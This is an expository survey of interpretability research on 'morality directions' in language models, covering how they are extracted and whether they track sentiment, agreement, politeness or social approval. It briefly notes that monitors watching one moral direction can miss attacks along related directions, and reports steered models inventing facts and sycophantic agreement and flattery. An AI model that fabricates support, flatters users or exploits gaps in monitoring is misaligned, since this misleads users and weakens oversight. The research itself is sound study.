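# Sentiment, politeness and social approval in the morality directions of language models

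## How a morality direction is extracted and how other qualities get into it

A morality direction is a line through a language model's internal activations along which texts about right conduct separate from texts about wrong conduct, or texts about moral matters from other texts. Researchers compute such lines from example sentences and use them to give new texts a moral score, to study how a model stores moral information, or to steer the model's output. The method comes from research on gender bias in word embeddings, where a single direction captured most of the difference between paired words. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, applied it to the language model BERT and reported the first "moral direction" in a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

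Researchers disagree about what a score along a morality direction measures. Writers tend to describe good deeds in pleasant words and bad deeds in harsh ones, and good deeds are often polite, customary and admired. Some researchers conclude that the directions carry moral content. Others hold that they carry a general contrast between good and bad, which puts a kind act and a sunny day on the same side. Still others suspect that they carry politeness, custom and social approval. An unwanted quality can enter a direction through the example sentences or can already be present in the model, so understanding the dispute requires knowing how a direction is extracted.

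### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, the hidden state or the residual stream. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose lists have 2,048 numbers, and one with 7.3 billion, whose lists have 4,096. Each list marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

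A direction is an arrow in this space, which researchers usually scale to length 1. To score a text, they multiply its activation by the direction entry by entry and add up the results. This sum is the inner product of the two, also called the projection of the text onto the direction. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. To compare two directions of length 1, researchers also take their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

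A text has many tokens, but the recipes need one activation per text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes the activation at the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all tokens. The choice matters because the model uses the last token's activation to predict the next word, so the closing words of a prompt can weigh heavily in that activation.

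### Three recipes

The simplest recipe is the difference of class means. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, took 48 sentences about morally good actions and 48 about morally bad ones. One good sentence tells of smuggling clean water into a war-torn city on foot, and one bad sentence of setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They ran all the sentences through the model, averaged the activations of each set at each layer, and subtracted:

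direction = mean(good) − mean(bad)

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced the same procedure for true and false statements under the name mass-mean probing. The procedure is not specific to morality. It has no parameters to tune, and it keeps every average difference between the two sets, whatever its source. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds a direction for valence (how positive or negative something is) by subtracting one mean from another and then removing ten other components from the result.

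A second way to extract the direction is to train a linear probe. This classifier multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "good" if the sum passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels. The activations whose sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary (a hyperplane), and the list of weights is a vector perpendicular to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats this vector as the direction of the concept. The weights, scaled to length 1, serve as the morality direction.

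High accuracy does not guarantee that a probe has found a well-determined direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. With only 64 examples for 2,049 parameters, many different boundaries can separate the two sets without error. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 random resamplings of the pairs and counted a direction as stable if the retrained directions had a mean cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

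*Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) gives the textbook formula for the linear classifier that separates the class means as far as possible relative to the spread within the classes. The formula is Σ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the data vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. It takes the difference of means and shrinks it along directions where texts of the same class differ a lot.

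The remaining method uses the first principal component, the line along which a set of points varies most. Schramowski and colleagues picked 54 verbs, some positive, some negative and some neutral. They put each verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it good behaviour to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averaged the ten resulting vectors. They used the first principal component of the 54 averages, which accounted for 25.64% of the variance, as the moral direction.

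The calculation uses no labels, but the choice of verbs builds in a judgement, because the positive and negative verbs came from an earlier method that had ranked actions by moral score. When Schramowski and colleagues drew verbs at random, the first component accounted for only 14.73% of the variance on average, and its scores correlated moderately or not at all with human answers. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, explain that the method can work because the templates hold the wording constant, which leaves the value judgement as the most salient difference. They call the verbs positively and negatively "connotated", which is a wider category than right and wrong. The verbs at the negative end of the finished direction are kill, murder, slaughter, brutalise and destroy. Those at the positive end are congratulate,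 compliment, welcome and smile, which are friendly gestures more than moral achievements.

### Steering and ablation

A direction that separates texts may still have no effect on what the model does. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h, so that h becomes h + αd, and researchers observe how the output changes as α grows or turns negative. α must be chosen carefully because a large enough push in any direction makes the text unusable. Yu and colleagues express α as a fraction of the typical length of the activations and report that the model keeps its general capability up to a fraction of 0.20. Ablation removes the component along the direction, so that h becomes h − (h·d)d, and anything the model can no longer do depended on that component. Cho and colleagues found that this subtraction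 gave unreliable results in their validation tests, so they subtracted the component twice, which reverses its sign. Steering can show that a direction is enough to change an answer, and ablation can show that the model relies on it. Neither method by itself shows what the direction represents, because pushing along a mixture of morality and friendliness changes both.

### Polarity directions and relevance directions

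Papers use "moral direction" for directions that come from two different contrasts. A polarity direction comes from contrasting good conduct with bad, as Cho and colleagues do. A relevance direction comes from contrasting morally loaded texts with neutral ones, as Reblitz-Richardson does. A rescue and a murder lie at opposite ends of a polarity direction but at the same end of a relevance direction.

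Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, steered 14 models with a polarity direction and a relevance direction. They used pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The difference concerns morality in some pairs and prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence in others. They computed the polarity direction by subtracting the unacceptable versions of the non-moral pairs from the acceptable ones. Steering with it made every model judge both versions of a pair more favourably, by 40% to 240% of the original gap between them. They computed the relevance direction by subtracting phrases about other norms from moral phrases. Steering with it made the models more likely to call something a moral matter when asked what kind of matter it was. It also lowered evaluations of every kind,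 so a high score on a relevance direction does not indicate approval.

A polarity direction is easy to confuse with valence, because good deeds mostly make for pleasant reading and bad deeds for unpleasant reading. A relevance direction is more easily confused with emotional intensity, because betrayal and rescue both stir the reader and a sentence about filing paperwork does not. Reblitz-Richardson computed six relevance directions, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions had a mean cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with only 0.013 for directions built in the same way for a set of non-moral concepts. Something common to the moral sentences explains the difference, and Reblitz-Richardson names generic "affective salience", roughly emotional charge, as the rival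 explanation not yet excluded.

Yu and colleagues contrasted moral violations with breaches of social convention, a tougher comparison than neutral text. They also ran VADER, a rule-based sentiment scorer, over their 1,325 one-sentence scenarios. The social-convention scenarios averaged +0.01, while the moral categories averaged between −0.19 for authority and +0.21 for loyalty. The moral categories did not all shift towards the negative, which is evidence against negative sentiment as the shared ingredient. The averages are weaker evidence against intensity of sentiment, because strongly positive and negative words can cancel out. Scores varied more within the moral categories (standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.31, against 0.13 for conventions), which suggests that more of the moral scenarios contain such words.

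### Four suspected confounds

Four non-moral qualities are often candidates for what a polarity direction registers. The raffle sentences below are adapted from a pair in Liga and colleagues, and the other pairs are invented.

| Quality | Meaning | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The valence that a text expresses | He won the raffle at the village fair. | He lost the raffle at the village fair. |
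| Politeness | The courtesy of the wording or the conduct | Would you mind closing the door? | Shut the door. |
| Conventionality | How closely conduct follows what people around usually do | She wore black to the funeral. | She wore orange to the funeral. |
| Social desirability | How good an answer or a trait makes its owner look | I read a book every week. | I have not opened a book in years. |

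The four overlap, but they come apart in ordinary cases. A courteous letter of dismissal is polite and carries bad news. Running ultramarathons is admired and unusual. Each can also part from morality, as when a swindler has perfect manners. People seem able to keep moral standards apart from other standards when they have simple enough material. Five annotators rated the pairs of Liga and colleagues without knowing which kind each pair was meant to be. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the pairs that the study kept averaged 2.8 if their authors had written them as moral and 0.2 if they had written them about another norm. (The study dropped the few pairs on which the annotators saw a second standard at work.)

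Behavioural evidence also suggests that sentiment affects models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated how acceptable conduct was, from 1 to 7, with and without an emotion added to an otherwise unchanged situation. Positive emotions such as pride raised the rating and negative ones such as fear lowered it, enough to reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift. There were exceptions, such as remorse, which is unpleasant but made conduct more acceptable, so the models' answers do not follow valence alone. The experiment measured answers and not activations, so it does not show whether the effect involves anything like a morality direction.

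### A toy model of the two routes

How could sentiment get into a morality score? The following toy model is an invention, and its numbers describe no real system. Let every text have a moral value m, which is +1 for good and −1 for bad, and a sentiment s, which is +1 for pleasant and −1 for unpleasant. Its activation is

x = m·u + s·v + noise

where u and v are directions of length 1 that carry moral value and sentiment, and the noise has variance 1 along every axis. A perfect morality score would respond to m and ignore s.

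#### Route (a): the data confound

Suppose that u and v are at right angles, so the model represents the two qualities separately. Suppose also that 90% of the researcher's examples describe good conduct in pleasant wording or bad conduct in unpleasant wording, so that m and s have a correlation of 0.8.

The average good text then has a moral value of 1 and a sentiment of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average bad text has values of −1 and −0.8. Subtracting the bad mean from the good mean gives 2u + 1.6v, which points along u + 0.8v. The cosine between this direction and the true moral direction u is 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or about 0.78.

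The optimal linear classifier does somewhat better. Sentiment still varies among good texts, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This adds to the noise, so the variance within a class is 1.36 along v but only 1 along u. Dividing each component of the difference of means by its variance gives u + (0.8/1.36)v, or about u + 0.59v, and the cosine with u rises to 0.86. The first principal component does worst. It is computed without labels, and moral value and sentiment vary equally in these examples, so it falls exactly halfway between u and v.

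| Recipe | Points along | Cosine with u | Score change if only moral value flips | Score change if only sentiment flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | u + 0.8v | 0.78 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Optimal linear classifier | u + 0.59v | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.01 |
| First principal component | u + v | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Real probes can do worse than the optimal classifier. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulated a label and an irrelevant attribute that agreed in 90% of 1,000 training examples, the same correlation as above, but made the irrelevant attribute five times as large in the data. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the attribute and failed on test data without the correlation. This happens because training favours small weights, and a quality that varies widely in the activations needs only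 a small weight to separate the examples. If sentiment is a larger signal than morality in a language model's activations, the direction found by an ordinary morality probe will shift towards sentiment.

Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data before training so that they vary equally along every axis. In the simulation, it brought the probe close to perfect accuracy as long as the examples outnumbered the irrelevant dimensions. It helps less when the signals themselves are noisy, because it removes the extra weight a signal gets from varying more but not the weight that comes from the correlation. Holstege and colleagues' formula for a whitened probe, applied to the toy model's values, gives a sentiment weight of 0.8/1.36 relative to the moral weight, the same 0.59 as before.

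A confound in the data can be a matter of wording rather than a quality of conduct. Liga and colleagues searched a small Llama model for features, which are candidate directions that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations, and kept those that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "is morally", whereas the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". When the researchers swapped the last words, the features' mean activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts and rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral ones. This suggests the features responded mostly to the word "morally" rather than to moral content.

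#### Route (b): representational overlap

Now let the examples be perfect. Good and bad conduct appear equally often in pleasant and unpleasant wording, so m and s are uncorrelated. This time the model stores the two qualities along partly shared lines, and u and v have a cosine of 0.3. Sentiment cancels out of both class means, and their difference is exactly 2u. The recipe has found the true moral direction. But the score of a text along u is

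x·u = m + 0.3s + noise

and a flip of sentiment with moral value held fixed moves it by 0.6, against 2 for a flip of moral value. A friendly description of a bad act scores higher than a blunt description of the same act, although no example taught the direction to favour friendliness.

#### What better examples can repair

Balanced examples cure route (a) because the fault lay in the examples. Once sentiment averages zero in both classes, the v term drops out of the difference of means and out of the optimal classifier, and both point along u. At right angles to v, that direction ignores sentiment altogether. (The first principal component gains nothing. With equal variance along u and v it has no reason to settle on either, and if sentiment varies more than moral value in the examples, it settles on sentiment.)

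In route (b), the examples are already balanced, and the overlap between u and v comes from the model's geometry. More balanced sentences only make the estimate of u more exact, including the part of u that lies along v. A linear classifier removes some of that part, because sentiment varies within each class and the classifier's formula reduces the component along v. In the toy model, the classifier's direction points along u − 0.15v, which cuts the effect of a sentiment flip from 0.6 to about 0.3. To remove the rest, a researcher has to estimate v separately and adjust the direction, or change the model.

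Balancing the examples also takes a lot of work, and it protects only against the qualities that the researcher thought to balance. Crossing moral value with all four suspected confounds, at two levels each, takes 32 kinds of sentence, and some are hard to write, such as one about a cruelty that makes its author look good. Real example sets rarely come near this, and both routes may well affect a real direction at once. Either route could explain a morality score that rises when a text merely becomes friendlier. A researcher can tell them apart by extracting the direction again from balanced examples and repeating the measurement. With the difference of means, the effect of a sentiment flip in the toy model then falls from 1.25 to zero under route (a) but stays at 0.6 under route (b).

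## The case that the direction is a general good–bad axis

Some researchers hold that a language model judges films, headlines, arguments and deeds along a single good–bad axis. On this view, a morality direction is that same axis, measured on texts about conduct. If they are right, a direction from moral sentences should also rank things unrelated to morality, and a direction from non-moral sentences should shift moral judgements. Liga and colleagues' steering results give this view some support, because their polarity direction came only from non-moral pairs.

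### Evaluation in word meaning

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why some ratings rose and fell together. They found three main ones: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (fast or slow). Evaluation accounted for by far the most variation. It included moral scales such as kind–cruel and honest–dishonest, but also non-moral ones such as beautiful–ugly and pleasant–unpleasant. Later studies found the same leading dimension in more than twenty language communities.

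Osgood found that when people rate many words, the largest factor their ratings share is whether the word stands for something good or bad, even though people can tell a cruel remark from an ugly building.

We can expect a similar axis in a language model because it learns by predicting the next word of texts that people wrote, and writers tend to keep their evaluations consistent. A hotel review that opens with "charming" is more likely to continue with "delicious" than with "filthy". Similarly, the word "and" usually joins adjectives of the same leaning, as in "honest and kind". Keeping a record of how favourable the text has been so far therefore helps the model predict the next word, and it can use the same record whether the subject is a hotel, a politician or a burglary.

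By the same reasoning, a separate moral signal is also of some use to a model, because any distinction that affects which words come next can improve prediction. A text is likely to go on to mention guilt, arrest or apology after a theft but not after a lost raffle, although both events are bad. Only experiments can therefore show how much of a morality direction is general evaluation.

### The sentiment direction

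Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a general good–bad axis in GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with two positive or two negative words. They then computed a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjectives by five methods, including the difference of means, a linear probe and the first principal component. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the five directions had pairwise cosines between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them.

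The direction also worked outside the template, in ordinary web text, where the tokens with the most extreme projections were mostly positive words at one end and negative words at the other. A word's projection also depended on its context. In "Don't doubt it", the projection at "doubt" started negative and became positive after a few layers.

To see how much a model relies on the direction, Tigges and colleagues ablated it while the model classified sentences from film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. For example, a model that classified 90% of the sentences correctly, where guessing gave 50%, would drop to about 60%. Ablating the direction only at commas caused almost half of the loss (36 of the 76 points). The model had collected the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas, which have no sentiment of their own.

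These experiments, which included no moral material, showed that one valence direction can account for most, but not all, of how a model judges film reviews. When the researchers swapped the values along their best direction between a positive and a negative text, Pythia's answer flipped every time on the template but only 53.5% of the time on real review phrases.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much a single sentiment direction leaves out. They wrote good and bad versions of 221 short events. In one, a restaurant moves a reservation and explains the change to its guests well or badly. They varied the tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic or restrained) and the audience (specialists, the general public, children or peers), which made 3,536 texts. For every matched pair, they subtracted the activation of the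 bad version from that of the good one, then summed and normalised these differences to get the shared sentiment direction.

For events not used to compute the shared direction, the average difference for each group of texts was closely aligned with it, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. But in individual pairs, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

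The two results are compatible because averaging cancels what is specific to each pair. Suppose the shared part makes up 20% of the squared length of every difference, and the other 80% is unrelated from one pair to the next. Averaging 48 pairs leaves the shared part at 0.2 and shrinks the rest to 0.8/48, or about 0.017. The shared part then makes up 92% of the average's squared length, and the cosine between the average and the shared direction is 0.96.

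A morality direction computed as a difference of class means is also an average of this kind. It can therefore be close to a general valence axis even if valence is a minor part of the difference between any one good deed and any one bad deed.

Some of the remainder in Du and colleagues' pairs came from the particular event, since the good and bad versions describe different outcomes. Some also varied with tone and audience, so tone is another possible confound in the data. A simple classifier identified a pair's tone from the remainder alone with accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above a shuffled-label baseline. When the researchers added the part specific to a tone to Llama's activations, the output moved towards that tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons and kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

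### The valence–assent axis

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) provide the most direct evidence for a common axis. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A for support or B for opposition, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and computed the first principal component of these activations over 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

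They did this separately for the two answer formats, and the two sets of components resembled each other most at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.761. At that layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component's correlation with the decision reached 0.3.

The same component also steered a different task, judging whether news headlines were positive or negative. Adding it made the model's judgements more positive, and subtracting it made them more negative. The model answered with the letters M and N this time, so the effect was not just a push towards the letter A. The effect also appeared when the model rated headlines from 0 to 9, with a regression slope of 0.839, the same as for its ratings of the value statements.

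Lu and colleagues computed two further axes with the same method. For a valence axis, the model classified 80 words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. For a truth axis, it answered "right" or "wrong" to 100 claims about which of two letters comes first in the alphabet. They projected the activations from each task onto both the new axis and the original one. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth. A test with sums such as "1+2=4" gave a correlation of 0.988. Because the axis seemed to represent both what is good and what the model accepts as true, they named it the valence–assent axis.

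They repeated the main tests in seven other models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering along the axis shifted judgements of both values and headlines in all eight models. The table compares the axes. Its last two columns show how well the axis separates the model's own "right" answers from its "wrong" ones, and true claims from false ones, in the alphabet task. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

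| Model | Valence: scores | Valence: axes | Truth: scores | Truth: axes | Separates own answers | Separates true from false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
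| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

The "scores" columns give the correlation between the projections of the same activations onto two axes, and the "axes" columns compare the axes entry by entry. The values in the "axes" columns are much lower. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the original axis has a correlation of only 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis.

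Scores on two axes can agree almost perfectly even when the axes point in rather different directions, because a task with two answers splits the activations into two groups. Suppose the groups lie at +5 and −5 along some line, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. Scores on an axis along that line and on another axis that has a cosine of 0.56 with it then have a correlation of 0.96, because the gap between the groups dominates both. Correlations like 0.964 are therefore to be expected from axes with a cosine of about 0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated axes would have a cosine close to zero, so the overlap is real, but the axes are better described as several axes with a large common part than as a single axis.

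### Goodness or agreement

The axis is taken from the point just before the model answers, and the "good" end of the value task was support for a statement. People can support a statement without finding its subject good, as when someone who thinks torture is terrible supports "Torture should be banned". The axis might therefore reflect agreement, or simply an upcoming "yes", rather than goodness.

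The alphabet task fits agreement better, since there is nothing good about *a* coming before *b*. The last two columns of the table also support agreement. In seven of the eight models, the axis separates the model's own answers better than it separates true claims from false ones. Gemma answered only 51% of the alphabet questions correctly, but the axis still tracked its answers perfectly. Lu and colleagues conclude from the smaller models that the axis mostly reflects the model's own confidence rather than whether its answers are correct.

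Steering also changed the model's arguments. The model had to reason before it answered, and a push towards the false answer often made it invent supporting facts. For example, it claimed that "ice" comes before "house" because *i* comes before *h*. When the model evaluated debatable claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth" in an open-ended task, the same push moved its conclusions from rejection to endorsement. Endorsing that claim doesn't require a more favourable view of aliens, so the axis at least partly controls whether the model agrees with a claim.

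The researchers ran a control with neutral words. The model chose between two words after a meaningless string of X's, with the order of the words balanced. In 80 pairs one word was positive and the other negative, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and in 20 pairs both were neutral, such as "apple" and "banana". Steering strongly shifted the choice in the positive–negative pairs (a slope of 0.795) but had no reliable effect in the neutral pairs (0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.080).

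The control shows that the push did not favour whichever word came first or disturb choices in general. It cannot separate goodness from agreement, however, because both predict the same result. "Correct" expresses agreement as much as praise, and neither "apple" nor "banana" expresses agreement. Results for pairs such as "gain" and "loss" alone would be more informative, because gaining something is pleasant but has little to do with saying yes.

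The truth axis has a related weakness because its answer words, "right" and "wrong", also express praise and blame. A model about to output "wrong" may show negative valence because of the word itself, regardless of how it evaluates the alphabet item. Using arbitrary letters as answers, as the researchers did for the value statements and the headlines, would rule out this explanation.

A sharper test would prompt a model to agree or disagree with opposite statements about the same conduct, such as "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is acceptable." An axis of agreement should give the two very different scores, while an axis of goodness should give both a low score because both are about stealing. The headlines provide a weaker version of this test, since calling a headline positive does not mean agreeing with it. The transfer to headlines is the study's best evidence that the axis represents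 valence as well as agreement, but it is not conclusive because "positive" was also the affirmative option in that task.

The answer affects which morality directions the finding applies to. A signal that arises when the model commits to an answer has little opportunity to enter an average over whole sentences, such as Reblitz-Richardson's. It could more easily enter a direction from the last token of a prompt that asks for a verdict. A general valence signal, on the other hand, could enter both. (If moral judgement is itself a kind of approval, as sentimentalists in philosophy hold, some of this overlap is no error.)

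### Ethical theories in a shared subspace

If models had only one evaluative axis, they should represent different ethical theories along that same axis. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It covered six moral systems, including deontology (judging acts by the rules they follow), utilitarianism (judging them by the welfare they produce) and virtue ethics (judging them by character).

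The result lies between full separation and a single axis. The moral signal that the models use occupies a subspace of activation space with only a few dimensions, which the study calls an endorsement subspace. Each system has its own direction in this subspace, but researchers can substitute one direction for another when they intervene on the model. How well this works depends on which system is the target.

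Two directions can be easy to tell apart and still be largely interchangeable. If they are 40 degrees apart, their cosine is 0.77, so a step along one also moves 77% of that distance along the other. If a model's verdict depends on the total movement within the plane containing both directions, a step along either one will change it.

The study also found the subspace in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, changed the subspace's shape, but later training on people's preferences did not change it much. Its presence in base models fits the idea that the axis comes from the statistics of text. Lu and colleagues suggest the same origin for their axis, but they examined only models already trained to follow instructions.

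A looser version of the general-axis view still holds here, in which evaluation occupies a shared subspace rather than a single direction. The difference matters in practice because a safeguard that monitors only one moral direction will miss an attack along another direction in the same subspace, as *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* points out.

Other evidence suggests more separation than this. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on scenarios for five kinds of ethical judgement in six models and tested each probe on the other kinds. Probes for deontology transferred partly to virtue, but probes for everyday moral judgements failed badly on scenarios about justice. This failure should not happen if the judgements share one axis of acceptability. However, the probes also depended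 partly on surface features of the benchmark templates, and a probe that has learned the wording of one template can fail on another even when the model represents both judgements in the same way.

Interchangeable directions may have something other than goodness in common. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one steering vector for Kantian deontology and one for utilitarianism in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each vector, they compared activations under an instruction to apply the theory with activations under a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons. Another model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

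Plain instructions raised the score of the requested theory relative to its rival by between three quarters of a point and a full point. The vectors had much less effect, and in the main experiment, answers under the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score. At the lower of two vector strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs of answers were identical word for word.

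The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

The specific part d made up only 5% to 8% of the squared length, which corresponds to a cosine between 0.84 and 0.90 for vectors of equal length.

Xu and Sun conclude that s mainly represents a request to apply some framework. It aligned more with the effect of an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with the effect of a filler paragraph as long as the theories' definitions. It also had a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared part of the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective, neither of which is a form of moral approval.

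The same method did separate an optimistic from a pessimistic tone. Each tone vector moved the answers towards its own tone, and at the higher of two strengths the pair had 25% to 40% of the effect of instructions. Steering could therefore give these models a positive or negative outlook, although it could not make them favour one of two ethical theories over the other. This is consistent with a strong valence axis and a weak representation of ethical theories, at least at the single layers used in most of the tests.

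Xu and Sun's result weakens the inference from interchangeable directions to a shared sense of good and bad. Two directions can replace each other because both lead the model to reason in a certain manner, so an "endorsement" subspace needs to be tested against that possibility as well as against mere agreement. However, their vectors come from instructions, and descriptions of good and bad deeds might share something else.

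### Dedicated and general-purpose features

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons to test whether a model answers moral questions with features dedicated to ethics or with the general-purpose features it uses for any text. They gave the model 54 prompts. Of these, 17 were dilemmas, policy questions or questions about ethics itself, 6 were role-plays, and 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies. An interpretability platform listed the most active neurons for each prompt, with a short description of what each neuron responds to. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words from a list that included "moral", "harm" and "fairness".

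About 5% of the listed neurons met this criterion in every group of prompts. When the platform grouped neurons by topic, the largest group was never about ethics. For the classic trolley problem, the largest groups concerned medical and scientific terms (172 neurons), trains (113), mathematics (110), law (89) and the Bible (82). Ethics came eighth, with 77. Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that the words in a prompt determine which features are most prominent, and that the model builds its moral answer from these general-purpose features. They acknowledge that medical and legal features may be a proper part of judging a medical or legal dilemma.

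Some of their own results also suggest that moral content has a special effect. When neurons were ranked by activation strength, the first ethics-related neuron had a median rank of 3 for the trolley prompts and 9 for the others. The trolley prompts contain almost no moral vocabulary. A prompt asking the model to rank moral values by importance was full of it, yet its first ethics-related neuron ranked 78th. The researchers suspect that a concrete choice about harming people activates these neurons more than moral words do. However, the platform pooled activity from the prompt and the model's reply, so moral vocabulary in the reply could have produced the same ranking.

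The study included no matched non-moral prompts, so it is unclear whether 5% is high or low. It also did not use ablation or steering to test whether the neurons affect the verdict, and a strongly active neuron may contribute nothing to it.

Its "general-purpose" features also differ from a general good–bad axis, because they concern the subject of a text, such as trains or medicine, rather than whether the text is favourable. Evidence that a model lacks dedicated ethics neurons fits both accounts. It also fits a distinct moral direction, because a direction can run through thousands of neurons and give each a small weight. None of those neurons would need a description that mentions ethics, so a count of descriptions would miss the direction.

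## The case that the direction tracks politeness, custom and social approval

Some researchers suspect that a morality direction tracks whether conduct is polite, customary and approved of by other people. Such a direction would differ from a general good–bad axis. It would give a low score to a harmless breach of manners and an ordinary score to a cruelty that everyone practises. Most of the evidence for this view comes from what models write. Fewer studies have looked inside models for directions that track these social standards, and those studies rarely compare such directions with a morality direction.

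### Politeness and praise

Politeness can influence a morality direction through the examples used to compute it, since many kind acts are courtesies. It can also enter through the method, as it did when Schramowski and colleagues included "Is it polite to …?" among their question templates.

Extracting a politeness direction is routine. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) computes politeness, sentiment and safety directions to control what a model writes. Its politeness direction is a difference of means over 100 polite and 100 impolite sentences, and the other two are built the same way. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) steered the formality of a model's answers along with other properties. But no published study seems to have measured the angle between a politeness direction and a morality, harmfulness or refusal direction.

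The measurement would need to control for sentiment, because polite sentences are also more pleasant than rude ones. Suppose a sentiment direction has a cosine of 0.6 with a politeness direction and 0.5 with a morality direction, and the politeness and morality directions have nothing else in common. Their cosine with each other is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even though politeness itself plays no part in the moral score. Their overlap would be evidence that the morality direction tracks politeness only if some of it remained after the researcher removed the sentiment component from both.

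The closest existing work, on praise, is *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). It asks whether one internal signal underlies both forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users too much and its tendency to flatter them too much. In the paper's examples, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask for the model's view. The reply could repeat or correct the claim, with or without a compliment such as "You are brilliant". The researchers varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, and used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They computed three directions as differences of means, one each for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and praise of the user.

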